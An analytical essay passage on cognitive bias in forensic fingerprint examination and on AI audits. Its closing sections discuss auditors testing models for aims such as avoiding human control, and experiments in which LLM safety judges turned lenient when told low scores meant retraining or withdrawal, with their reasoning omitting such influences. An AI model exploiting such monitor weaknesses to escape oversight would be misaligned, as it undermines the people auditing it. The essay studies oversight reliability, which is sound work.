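They also divided the work between a case manager and an analyst. The case manager knows the whole case and decides what to test and how, because the best way to extract DNA can depend on the material the stain was on. The analyst interprets the results and sees only what the case manager passes on. Under ACE-V, fingerprint examiners were already supposed to analyse the latent print first, but in 2004 the FBI relied on examiners' own discipline to do this and required no record of it.

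### What LSU added

The 2008 procedure let analysts change their first interpretation as often as they liked, provided they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this too permissive, because documenting a change makes possible bias easier to see but doesn't prevent it. They kept the order of work, proposed it for forensic comparisons in general, and added confidence ratings and limits on revision. For a fingerprint, the steps would be:

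1. The examiner studies the latent print alone and records its features.
2. The examiner rates their confidence in this reading, for instance by marking features green if certain, yellow if less certain and red if questionable.
3. The examiner receives the exemplar and compares the two prints.
4. The examiner may revise the first reading, but only within limits that the laboratory has set in advance.
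5. The examiner logs each change and the reason for it.

Dror and colleagues suggested several limits. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or the proportion of the original features that an examiner may change. It could let examiners add features but not remove them. Or the limit could depend on how confident the examiner was in each feature. Examiners could revise tentative features fairly freely, but changing one they had been confident about would trigger a blind review by a colleague or be forbidden.

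Limits on revisions seem most sensible when they are based on the examiner's confidence. A simple cap treats a revised judgment about a smudge the same as the reversal of something the examiner had called obvious. A rule against deletions would not restrict most revisions, because the examiners studied by Ulery and colleagues added far more minutiae than they deleted. Circular reasoning can easily produce additions too.

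Examiners could get round limits based on confidence by rating everything as doubtful, which would leave them free to change any of it later. As a partial remedy, Dror and colleagues suggest that when an examiner gives many low ratings, several examiners should analyse the trace independently and agree on what it shows before any of them sees the reference sample. Having to call in colleagues would give examiners a reason not to understate their confidence.

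### Why not forbid changes altogether?

A total ban would be simpler and would stop an examiner from reading the exemplar's features into the latent print. However, seeing the exemplar can also help an examiner notice a real mistake or oversight. In 2009 Dror suggested that a strict ban might be "throwing the baby out with the bathwater", according to the 2011 review by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

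The FBI and Noblis study of examiners' markings suggests how much a ban would cost. Most of the identifications that relied on eight or fewer minutiae included at least one that was missing from the first reading. Nearly all the identifications in the study were correct, so a ban would have cost many correct identifications in order to prevent very few false ones. (The balance would be less one-sided for candidates from a database search, most of whom are innocent.)

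A ban on adding features later might also encourage examiners to mark every speck in the first step that could turn out to be useful. If they did, they would have many doubtful specks to choose from once they saw the exemplar.

### LSU-E and the order of everything else

LSU assumes that there is a trace to compare with a reference sample. A pathologist or a crime scene investigator often has no such pair, but still receives many pieces of information in some order. In 2021 Dror and the psychologist Jeff Kukucka published an expanded version, LSU-E, for any kind of forensic decision. They wanted it to reduce noise as well as bias. Under LSU-E, the laboratory or the examiner decides in advance which information to use and puts it in order by three criteria:

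- Biasing power is how strongly the information inclines an examiner towards a particular conclusion. Less biasing information comes first.
- Objectivity is how little room the information leaves for different interpretations. More objective information comes first.
- Relevance is how essential the information is to the task. The most essential information comes first, and examiners should never see information that is irrelevant.

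*Operation makalu air crash* (Dahal, Chaudhary and Agrawal, 2023) illustrates the criteria with dental identification. A photograph of the teeth is usually more objective than a dentist's chart, so the examiner should see it first. Records of fillings and crowns are essential and should come before a history of gum disease. The examiner doesn't need to know about tooth bleaching.

They also describe a near miss after a cargo plane crashed in Nepal in 2018, killing two crew members. Just before the dental examination, a colleague told the forensic dentist that one of the men had lost an upper right back tooth. The dentist glanced into the first body's mouth, saw a gap there, and was inclined to consider the man identified. But the department's rules required a full examination of both bodies, and the second man was missing an upper left molar. Because the family could have confused left with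 right, the team set the dental information aside and relied on physical features and belongings.

Dahal and colleagues treat this as a misidentification that the rules prevented. But the estimated ages suggest that the dentist's first guess was right, since the first body was clearly the older man's and his family had reported the missing tooth. Even so, one gap in the teeth was much weaker evidence than it had seemed, and the dentist learned this only by doing the examination that had seemed unnecessary after the tip.

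### A worksheet for the laboratory

The three criteria are abstract, so Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022) turned them into a worksheet in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*. The user enters a piece of information and its source, rates it from 1 to 5 on each criterion, explains the ratings, and writes down how to limit any harm. Low ratings are better, so the user rates subjectivity and irrelevance instead of objectivity and relevance. The researchers suggest the ratings below, among others, for a fingerprint case, and the handling follows from their advice.

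| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | Handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent print | 1 | 3 | 1 | Analyse and record first |
| Suspect's exemplar | 4 | 4 | 1 | Reveal once the latent print is on record |
| Database ranking and scores | 4 | 4 | 3 | Reveal after a first comparison |
| Another examiner's conclusion | 4 | 3 | 5 | Withhold from the verifier |
| Suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 | Withhold |

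Quigley-McBride and colleagues filled in the worksheet for the Mayfield case. Their suggestion for handling just one item, the database ranking, takes several steps. One analyst runs the search and shuffles the candidates, and a second analyst compares them with the latent print in that random order. The second analyst can then see the original ranks and scores, but must document and justify any change of mind.

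The worksheet works best when a case manager fills it in before anything reaches the examiner. An examiner who fills it in alone has to read about the confession to rate it as irrelevant, so the rating comes too late to help.

The numerical ratings seem more precise than the evidence supports. The researchers rate a confession highest for biasing power and a verified alibi slightly lower, but the studies they cite for confessions tested novices comparing handwriting and experts reading polygraphs. When Dror and Charlton tested fingerprint experts in 2006, all four conclusions that changed after misleading stories changed in the suspect's favour. The researchers don't specify a rating above which examiners should never see the information, but they recommend basing any such cut-off on experiments where possible.

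They also get an important fact about the Mayfield case wrong. They say the examiners knew Mayfield was on an FBI watch list, and CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) adds that his religion might have biased the examiners. Green knew neither when he declared the match, so withholding that information could have helped only later, when the laboratory refused to reconsider.

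### Evidence line-ups

In an ordinary comparison, the examiner receives one exemplar and knows that it is the suspect's. In an evidence line-up, the examiner receives it along with "fillers", samples from people who could not have left the trace, and doesn't know which sample is the suspect's. Knowing about a confession therefore gives the examiner no reason to favour any of them. If the examiner matches the trace to a filler, the laboratory can also tell at once that this is an error, whereas errors in real casework are almost never detected so quickly.

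*Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025) reports an experiment with 347 American undergraduates, who watched a short training video and then judged eight latent prints each. In half the cases, the suspect had left the print. Some students compared each latent print with the suspect's print alone. The others were also given three filler prints, and learned of their mistake whenever they chose one.

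| Student's answer | Suspect's print alone | Line-up of four |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the suspect, who had left the print | 67.7% | 38.5% |
| Matched the suspect, who had not left it | 35.7% | 13.2% |
| Matched a filler, when the suspect had left the print | None to choose | 40.8% |
| Matched a filler, when the suspect had not left it | None to choose | 60.1% |
| "No match", when the suspect had left the print | 32.3% | 20.7% |
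| "No match", when the suspect had not left it | 64.3% | 26.7% |

The line-up cut false matches to innocent suspects by nearly two thirds, but students did not become better at avoiding false matches overall. When the suspect was innocent, they matched the latent print to somebody 73 per cent of the time with a line-up and 36 per cent of the time without one. Most of the errors with a line-up were matches to fillers, whom nobody would prosecute.

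The line-up made a match to the suspect stronger evidence of guilt. Matches were 2.9 times as common for guilty suspects as for innocent ones, compared with 1.9 times in the ordinary comparison. But the line-up made "no match" weaker evidence of innocence, with the corresponding ratio falling from 2.0 to 1.3. Students using line-ups also missed many more correct matches. The feedback did not make them more realistic about their abilities. They were more overconfident in their matches than students who made ordinary comparisons, and a second experiment with forensic science students had the same result.

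Trained examiners would choose far fewer fillers, and they could answer "inconclusive", which these students could not. We therefore can't use the figures to predict how a line-up would perform in a crime laboratory, but they show that a line-up can involve a trade-off between protecting innocent suspects and identifying guilty ones.

A line-up would probably not have prevented Mayfield's misidentification. It hides which print belongs to the suspect, but there was no suspect when Green made his comparison, and he was already choosing from a list of 20 candidates. Mayfield's print stood out because it was similar to the one from Madrid, and it would have stood out among fillers too, unless somebody had found other prints that were equally similar.

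### What LSU would have changed for Latent Fingerprint 17

LSU would have required Green to make a full record of the Madrid print at the start. The seven minutiae he marked for the database search, five of which he later changed, only roughly indicate what that record would have contained.

A cap on changes to the original features would easily have caught Green's. If the laboratory had let examiners alter a quarter of them, he could have altered only one. A cap on additions could also have mattered. If he had been allowed to add half as many points again to the seven on record, he could have charted ten instead of 15. To chart all 15, he would have needed a supervisor's approval, though probably from Wieners, who agreed with him.

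The rule that examiners may add features but not delete them would have done much less, because at least four of the five charted points missing from Daoud's finger were additions, which the rule allows.

The effect of limits based on confidence is harder to judge. Most of Green's changes were between ridge endings and forks, which are hard to tell apart in a poor print. He might well have rated his first readings of them as doubtful, and the limits would then have allowed him to revise them. In that case, the protection would have come from having other examiners analyse the print before anyone saw a candidate, which the large number of doubtful features should have led the laboratory to do. Working without Mayfield's print, those examiners would probably not have marked the five false points, which had little or no support in the latent print itself.

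LSU would also have exposed Green's use of pores and dots. He looked for them only during the comparison, so the log would have shown every one he relied on as a late addition. LSU might not have exposed his treatment of the upper left of the print. If Green had recorded at the start that this area seemed to come from the same touch as the rest, he would have had to reverse that judgment to explain why Mayfield's finger lacked its minutiae. But Moses could not tell during his own first analysis whether the area came from the same finger, and an examiner who recorded that doubt could still have decided later that it did not.

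The Madrid print also shows the danger of banning all revisions. Only four of Green's seven original points agreed with Daoud's finger. If Green had been unable to revise any of them, the other three would have counted against Daoud, who actually left the print. Under the one-discrepancy rule, any one of them could have been enough to exclude him.

LSU could not have removed the resemblance between the two men's fingerprints, which the Inspector General listed first among the causes of the error. An unbiased examiner would have found fewer points of agreement and more unexplained differences, and should have judged the comparison inconclusive. But because there was no agreed threshold for a match, some examiners might still have thought the ten real points of similarity were enough.

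### How the FBI adopted a linear method

By 2011 the FBI required its examiners to complete and document their analysis of a latent print before looking at any known print. If they relied on information during the comparison that differed from their first analysis, they had to record it separately. Verifiers had to follow the same steps. The laboratory called this "linear" ACE-V and adopted it partly in response to the finding that circular reasoning had contributed to the Mayfield error.

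Examiners also had to trace the ridges in sequence instead of jumping between features that looked alike. The heads of the two latent print units, one of whom was Wieners, overstated the linear method's effect when they told the Inspector General that it eliminated circular reasoning. The procedures described in the review required examiners to document their changes but did not limit them, so the FBI's method was closer to the 2008 proposal than to LSU.

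The Inspector General noticed some of the gaps in the written procedures, which did not explicitly prohibit circular reasoning or tell examiners to give less weight to features they had noticed only after seeing the exemplar. FBI trainers did warn that any reanalysis during the comparison "should be treated with caution". One unit head admitted that examiners with a question were more likely to consult the procedures than the training materials, so the Inspector General would have preferred the warning to be in the procedures. He nevertheless closed the recommendation.

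A separate rule dealt with explanations like the double touch. An examiner who attributed a difference to distortion now needed physical evidence of it from the analysis of the latent print, and had to be as confident in the explanation as in the identification. This rule might have done more than the linear method to prevent the Mayfield error, because the FBI's examiners had only a gap in the print to support their theory of a second touch.

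The FBI told the Inspector General that it had not issued a report with a known fingerprint error since 2004. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because false matches rarely come to light, and the laboratory had also introduced blind verification and expanded its ACE-V training from about four hours to six weeks.

### Who else uses it?

In 2015 the National Commission on Forensic Science, an advisory body, recommended that all forensic laboratories take steps to keep irrelevant information from their analysts, and that the bodies that write American standards specify which information is relevant to common tasks.

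Quigley-McBride and colleagues write that a growing number of laboratories use LSU, but that few have published accounts of how they do it. They cite three, which cover firearms (by researchers at the Netherlands Forensic Institute), bloodstain patterns and the insects found on bodies. *Science serving justice* describes another approach, a tool that Camilleri and colleagues developed and introduced to manage bias according to risk, for example by removing irrelevant facts about a case. These accounts show that working laboratories can control what their examiners see, but are not evidence that the examiners make fewer mistakes as a result.

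### Has anyone tested it?

The biologist Jeffrey Wells raised this problem as soon as the 2008 proposal appeared. He shared the concern about bias, but objected that nobody knew how often it affected DNA analysis, and that if laboratories adopted the procedure, nobody would know whether it had helped. Krane and colleagues agreed that research was needed, but replied that it would be foolish to assume in the meantime that DNA analysts were immune to such a general human tendency. They added that scientists in most other fields already use blind procedures when they rely on subjective judgment.

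This is a good reason to try an easy precaution before the evidence is complete, but Wells's objection still largely stands. Very few experiments have tested sequencing. The most direct ones did not involve fingerprints or forensic examiners, and they found no benefit.

*Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) tested sequencing in criminal risk assessment, where psychologists estimate how likely an offender is to commit another crime. The 308 participants were mostly laypeople. Each read about a fictitious man imprisoned for raping a colleague and scored him on a standard risk scale. The researchers then told them that the correct result was below-average risk and asked how closely their assessment would follow it.

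One group received only the facts needed for the scale. A second also received irrelevant facts before using the scale. A third received the same irrelevant facts only after using the scale and learning the correct result. The irrelevant facts led people to depart further from the scale, and receiving them later did not reduce this effect. The results were 6.45 times as probable if sequencing had no effect as they were if it reduced the bias.

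Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected that this was not a fair test of LSU-E, which would have withheld the irrelevant facts completely. They also criticised telling participants the correct score, which no expert would learn in real work. Oberlader and Verschuere answered in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025) that psychologists usually have to read the whole file and have little guidance on which facts are relevant, so withholding all the irrelevant ones is often unrealistic. They had given participants the correct score so that everyone would start from the same point.

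The objection about the score seems stronger. Sequencing is mainly meant to protect the first judgment, made before the biasing information arrives. The researchers corrected everyone's first judgment, which removed most of what sequencing could have protected. They had good reasons for the design, but it mainly tested whether people who have already seen the right answer can resist irrelevant facts that arrive before their final decision, and apparently they can't.

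A second experiment avoided part of this problem. In *Blind to the Truth?*, 467 participants scored a victim's statement on four criteria meant to indicate whether it was credible, and then judged its credibility overall. They received information about the case before the scoring, after it, or not at all. Receiving the information first had no effect on the scores. But the information strongly biased the overall judgment, and delaying it until after the scoring did not reduce that bias.

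Both experiments suggest that controlling the order of information does little to improve a final decision if the person has seen everything by then. A fingerprint examiner using LSU also makes the final decision after seeing the exemplar. We should therefore expect order alone to help less than other parts of the procedure, such as limiting revisions and withholding irrelevant facts entirely, although neither experiment tested limits on revision.

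The FBI and Noblis study provides some indirect evidence on those limits, because its examiners recorded the latent print first and could then revise their record freely. A limit would have flagged the study's one false identification, which relied almost entirely on features added later. But it would also have flagged most of that examiner's other comparisons, because the examiner routinely started again. A supervisor might soon have learned to ignore the warnings.

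A proper test would randomly assign examiners to use linear sequential unmasking (LSU) or their ordinary method on the same pairs of similar prints from different sources, and count the false matches. It would have to be large. If LSU cut the rate of false matches from 10 to 5 per cent, researchers would need about 430 judgments in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

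### Masked assessors in clinical trials

The nearest good measurements come from medicine. In some clinical trials, two assessors judge the same outcome, but only one knows which treatment each patient received. In 2012, Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues combined 21 such trials and found that assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its benefit by an average of 36 per cent, measured by the odds ratio. For example, if masked assessors found that a treatment multiplied the odds of a bad outcome by 0.80, unmasked assessors would typically put the figure at about 0.51.

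The 36 per cent estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4 to 57 per cent. A larger 2020 study by Helene Moustgaard and colleagues compared masked trials with separate, unmasked trials of similar treatments and found no clear difference on average. That comparison is less direct because the trials could have differed in other ways, but it gives reason not to treat 36 per cent as a general rule.

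These trials support hiding information that the assessor doesn't need. An assessor can judge whether a wound has healed without knowing which treatment the patient received, much as an examiner can compare prints without hearing about a confession. The trials offer less support for the distinctive part of LSU, which is how it handles information that the examiner must eventually see.

### Cost, lost context and resistance

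Linear sequential unmasking takes more time than an ordinary comparison, and using a case manager also takes a second person's time. An Office of Justice Programs summary of an American research project on these methods also mentions the practical difficulties of masking. In a small laboratory, one person may receive the evidence, talk to the detectives and compare the prints.

Most of the procedure doesn't need a case manager. One examiner can document the features of a latent print before opening the file with the exemplar, and the FBI made this routine. An examiner who searches a database has to mark some of those features anyway. Laboratories could reserve the more expensive steps, such as having several examiners analyse a print independently, for unclear prints, where bias is most likely to matter.

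Krane and colleagues worried that case managers, where labs use them, might accidentally reveal case information to analysts, and suggested a formal information barrier between the two. A case manager who knows about a confession could also be biased when choosing what to test. LSU moves this risk from the analyst to the case manager without removing it, although others can check a choice about which stain to test more easily than an impression of a blurred ridge.

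A more serious objection is that examiners may lose information they need. Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in *Letter to the Editor re*, cite the death of George Floyd, whom a Minneapolis police officer killed in 2020 by kneeling on his neck. To avoid bias, the pathologist chose not to watch the widely seen video of the killing before the autopsy. Freeman and Strömmer say that hiding the wrong information could be disastrous, and argue that the circumstances of a sudden death in custody should be a starting point for the autopsy. The autopsy found no obvious injury to the airway but found fentanyl and heart disease, so the physical evidence from the body could have been misleading on its own.

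LSU-E allows a pathologist to use such a video. Two of its three criteria favour showing the video early, because it is highly relevant and more objective than a witness's account. The third, biasing power, favours showing it late. The criteria alone don't settle when to show it, but a pathologist could record the first external findings, watch the video, and then finish the autopsy knowing what to look for. This would keep most of the benefit of an independent first look without risking a missed test.

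Freeman and Strömmer suggest a further check: imagining the same facts with different people. Would anyone have listed the fentanyl as a cause of death if a large man had knelt on the neck of a small, handcuffed woman until she died? If changing the identities changes the answer, an investigator should probably be shielded from them. The check takes little effort, but it relies on people noticing their own bias, which they are generally bad at.

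Some examiners resist LSU because they think the problem of bias is exaggerated. Brent Ostrum read the eight studies that Krane and colleagues had cited as evidence of bias in forensic work. Half had tested only students, one was a meta-analysis of two earlier experiments, and the rest gave mixed results, including one with 180 mental health experts that found no significant bias. His criticism was fair in the late 2000s. Since then, the evidence of bias has improved much more than the evidence that LSU reduces it.

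Examiners have a selfish reason to adopt procedures meant to reduce bias. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite research in which mock jurors gave more weight to an expert who had followed them. Jurors are right to prefer an expert who never heard about a suspect's confession, but they may also assume that the procedure makes a false match less likely. Nobody has yet measured whether linear sequential unmasking does.

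## What do AI auditors know in advance, and does such knowledge sway judgments?

An AI audit examines an AI model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, or for unwanted aims, such as avoiding human control. The auditor may be a person, a team or another AI system. Developers test their own models, and some of this work is checked by outsiders, including government institutes and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledge is voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing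 their work.

Like fingerprint examiners, AI auditors often have to interpret ambiguous evidence. If a model deletes a file it wasn't told to touch, it may have misread the task or been hiding something. An auditor who knows that the developer considers the model safe has reason to prefer the first explanation, while one who expects to find a dangerous model has reason to prefer the second.

### What outside reviewers had read

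In August 2026 Anthropic produced a Risk Report, which sets out how dangerous the company thinks its models are. METR has reviewed at least two sections of it. One of these reviews, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on the internal version of the report, so it judged Anthropic's argument from Anthropic's own account of the evidence. It describes itself as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company but kept its conclusions.

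METR saw much more for its next review. In October, Abdullahi reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026) that Anthropic was giving METR's researchers the same level of access to internal systems as its employees. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the risk from AI systems that do AI research, METR had a private version of the Risk Report and extensive other unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

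A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. Expectations probably matter most with evidence of this kind, as they do with a blurred fingerprint. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders can't reread it and form their own opinion.

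None of this shows that Anthropic's view biased METR's. Anyone who reviews a risk report has to read it, and the partial disagreement in November is mildly reassuring because it shows that the reviewers were not simply deferring. But we can't tell what they would have concluded from the same data without seeing Anthropic's assessment.

Financial auditors face a similar risk. They routinely estimate what a figure in a company's accounts should be, for example from last year's costs, and compare the estimate with the recorded figure. An auditor who has already seen the recorded figure could unintentionally choose assumptions that lead to it, so that the two would agree even if the company's figure was wrong.

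### When people know that a model is usually right

Evaluators of an AI system usually know something about its record. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well people judge a model's answers when they know it is right most of the time, but not always. They recruited 192 participants online and gave each four difficult two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right for exactly three of each participant's four.

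Participants answered 55 per cent of the questions correctly on their own and 71 per cent after consulting the model. The model alone scored 75 per cent, so participants would have done better to accept all its answers.

Participants did worst when the model was wrong, which is when an evaluator is most needed. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them (38 per cent) answered it correctly. Tossing a coin would have given about 96 correct answers. When the model was right, participants were correct about 82 per cent of the time.

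Even the figure of 72 is higher than the number of errors participants caught. In 20 of these conversations, the model supported the correct answer when asked. In another 12, the participant was right for some other reason, such as entering the opposite of the intended answer or already knowing the subject. In the remaining 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the right answer from what it told them, which means they caught about one error in five.

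Accepting every answer would have scored better but caught no errors. An auditor can therefore be right more often without providing a useful check, as can a fingerprint examiner who follows a confession.

Half the participants read arguments for both possible answers before they questioned the model. They shifted less towards the model's answer and caught more of its errors, but their overall accuracy did not clearly improve. In a second experiment, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

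Recchia and colleagues gave all participants the same information about the model's record, so we can't tell how much that information affected their trust in the model. The participants were also laypeople answering factual questions, whereas professional auditors have expertise and look for signs of danger.

Expertise may become less of a protection, though. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model did better than either did alone. They found that this was probably in part because the people knew things the model did not. Auditors will have less of this advantage as models improve.

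### Information about the consequences of a verdict

Developers and researchers now leave much of the grading of AI systems to language models, called LLM judges. The effects of context are easier to test on these judges than on fingerprint experts. Dror had to retest experts on cases they had judged years earlier, but a language model normally doesn't retain its last verdict, so researchers can present the same answer again immediately and change only the surrounding text.

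Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, did this with 1,520 answers. Some were safe, some were refusals, some were openly harmful, and others were borderline, such as one that explained which household chemicals react dangerously but left out the safety warnings. Three judges labelled every answer safe or unsafe under four conditions, for 18,240 judgments in total. In one condition, the instructions mentioned no consequences. Each of the other three included a short statement that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently withdrawn, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

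All three statements tended to make the judges more lenient. Gupta and colleagues had expected this of the first two, but they had expected the third to make the judges stricter. The paper reports that the share of unsafe verdicts fell or stayed the same in 58 of 72 comparisons on two sets of safety questions, HarmBench and WildGuard. Its detailed results show 56, with 46 falls and 10 cases of no change. The table gives the percentage of borderline answers each judge called unsafe.

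| Judge and question set | No consequence | Low scores: retraining | Low scores: withdrawal | High scores: wide release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, HarmBench | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, HarmBench | 33.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, HarmBench | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, WildGuard | 41.3 | 41.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, WildGuard | 34.9 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 37.2 |
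| DeepSeek-V3, WildGuard | 43.3 | 40.7 | 40.0 | 39.3 |

The largest fall on these two sets was 9.8 percentage points, from 33.1 to 23.3 per cent. It came from the statement that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users, although the paper's abstract links it to a warning about low scores. Leniency is hard to justify in that case, since a mistake would expose those users to an unsafe model.

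The effect is also much less consistent than the total across all 72 comparisons suggests. On HarmBench, unsafe verdicts fell in 30 of 36 comparisons, and the average change was a fall of 2.7 points. On WildGuard, they fell in only 16 of 36, and the average change was a fall of 0.5 points. Gupta and colleagues calculate that chance would produce such a lopsided result less than one time in 1,000, but this wrongly treats the 72 comparisons as independent. All three statements share a baseline, so if a judge was unusually strict in the baseline condition, all three comparisons would show a fall.

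It is also unclear whether the stated consequences caused the difference. The other three sets of instructions all included a notice of "important context" about the evaluation, while the baseline had no extra text. Any such notice might make judges more lenient, which would explain why statements with opposite implications had similar effects. A condition with the notice but no consequences would have tested this.

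DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so Gupta and colleagues searched that reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences. They found none in 4,560 judgments, and concluded that people could not detect the bias by reading a judge's reasoning. They may be right, but finding none suggests that the search may not have worked properly. The search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which we would expect to appear occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, even if the judge ignored the statement.

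### Other people's opinions

The verifiers in the Mayfield case knew a colleague's conclusion before they started. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) put LLM judges in a similar position. A language model answered a question, read the supposed views of six people, and answered again. The six people were all correct, all wrong or evenly split. Judges then rated the second answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, once without seeing the six views and once with them.

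The researchers used 500 questions from each of three collections. Four small open models, which anyone can download, judged the answers to all of them. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, judged only the answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a collection about common misconceptions.

Seeing the six views changed the judges' ratings of identical answers, but not all in the same direction. On TruthfulQA, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when the six people were right and lower ratings when they were wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and both OpenAI models did the opposite. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings hardly changed.

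The more common pattern could be a contrast effect, since a mediocre answer may look better beside six wrong opinions than beside six right ones. However, the analysis did not account for whether the six people agreed with the answer, so it can't show whether a judge was following their opinions or reacting against them. Some of the change may also have been justified, because six correct opinions can help a judge recognise a wrong answer.

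When judges err in opposite directions, averaging their ratings doesn't necessarily cancel the errors, because the average depends on which judges the evaluator includes. Guerra and colleagues point out that this choice can favour a desired conclusion, even if nobody intends it to. An outside auditor would therefore want to know how a developer chose its judges.

The judges also disagreed a good deal when they saw no opinions. Agreement among the four open models was 0.235, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Without an answer key, they gave a rating of 4 or 5 to only 73 per cent of answers known to be correct, compared with 97.5 per cent when they had one. Hiding other people's opinions would remove one source of error but leave a lot of noise.

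The opinions had a clearer effect on the model answering the questions. On TruthfulQA, its answers supported a particular false claim an estimated 14 per cent of the time when it saw no opinions, 33 per cent after six wrong ones and 9 per cent after six right ones. If several AI systems confer during an audit, a mistaken majority could change the others' conclusions in the same way.

### Labels that say who wrote an answer

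Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six models to choose the better of two factual answers or two short stories. They labelled one text as written by a human and the other as written by a language model, then swapped the labels. The models tended to favour whichever text had the human label. For the stories, swapping the labels changed the rate at which GPT-4o chose the first one by 16 percentage points, and Gemma-3-27B's rate by 45 points.

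Attributing an answer to an expert also affected judgments. In *The Silent Judge*, an earlier version of this research, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o pairs of factual answers, one attributed to an expert and the other to an unknown source. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62 per cent of the time when that answer had the expert label, and 44 per cent of the time when the second did.

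An expert label is some evidence of quality, since experts probably write better answers on average. But the judge's task was to assess the text, and its verdict would mislead anyone who assumed it reflected the text alone. A judge told which company built a model might similarly credit the model for the company's reputation, although these experiments did not test that.

The judges' explanations mentioned the human or language-model label at most 2 per cent of the time, which supports the concern that a judge's stated reasons can omit an influence. But when the labels gave the author's supposed ethnicity, two models mentioned it in 25 and 46 per cent of their explanations of factual answers, even though it had almost no effect on which answer they chose. An auditor who relies on explanations could therefore miss a real influence or find one that isn't there.

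### Judges that ignored irrelevant information

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) found that safety judges were much harder to sway. The experiment asked 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and three models built specifically to judge safety, to decide whether users' requests were safe. One set of 194 requests contained slang or references to events that were probably too recent to be in the judges' training data. Explaining the unfamiliar term raised the judges' scores on this set by about 10 per cent on average, while adding an explanation that belonged to a different request made no notable difference.

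Stable overall scores can hide changes in individual verdicts, as they did in the 2025 face recognition experiment. Here, in a second set of requests in four languages, judges kept the same verdict for over 70 per cent of requests whatever explanation they received, but their verdicts on the rest changed.

More importantly, the irrelevant explanations gave the judges no reason to expect a particular verdict. A misplaced definition of a slang word is much more like the emotional crime report that had no detectable effect on the Metropolitan Police's fingerprint experts than like a confession or a developer's statement that its model is safe. The result therefore doesn't contradict the experiments by Gupta, Guerra and their colleagues. It suggests that LLM judges can ignore information that has nothing to do with the question, but provides little evidence of whether they can ignore information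 that points to an answer.

Alloula and colleagues also found that judges had trouble setting aside what they had learned in training. When the researchers changed the definition of "unsafe", the judges should have changed more than 15 per cent of their verdicts on the four-language set, but they changed only about 5 per cent. They followed the new definitions more than twice as well when told to sort requests into classes 1 and 2, with no mention of safety. The word "safety" apparently led them to apply the standard they already had. That standard resembles the expectations forensic experts form from past cases, and withholding the developer's opinion would not remove it.

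### From these experiments to professional auditors

Most of the judges in these experiments were small by current standards or fairly old. Gupta and colleagues used three open models, and the four open models in Guerra and colleagues' experiment have only 7 to 9 billion parameters. The experiments with labels used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. Stronger models may be less easily swayed, but the evidence for this is thin. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were tested only in the experiment with the least suggestive information, so their stability there doesn't show that they would resist a developer's opinion. GPT-5.4-mini, the newest judge shown other people's opinions, was influenced by them.

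None of these experiments tested professional AI auditors. Recchia and colleagues tested laypeople and gave all of them the same expectation. The experiments with LLM judges varied the context but never added a developer's assessment of its own model. A direct test would give auditors the same evidence about a model and show the developer's assessment to only half of them, chosen at random.

Such a test might find that auditors relax when they know a developer expects a clean result, or that they look harder for whatever the developer missed. In 2009, fingerprint experts who saw the supposed conclusions of a famous examiner became more reluctant to declare a match. Professional AI auditors could likewise become more suspicious after reading a reassuring risk report, which would also be a bias if the evidence didn't justify it.

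## How could an audit of an AI model be shielded in the same way?

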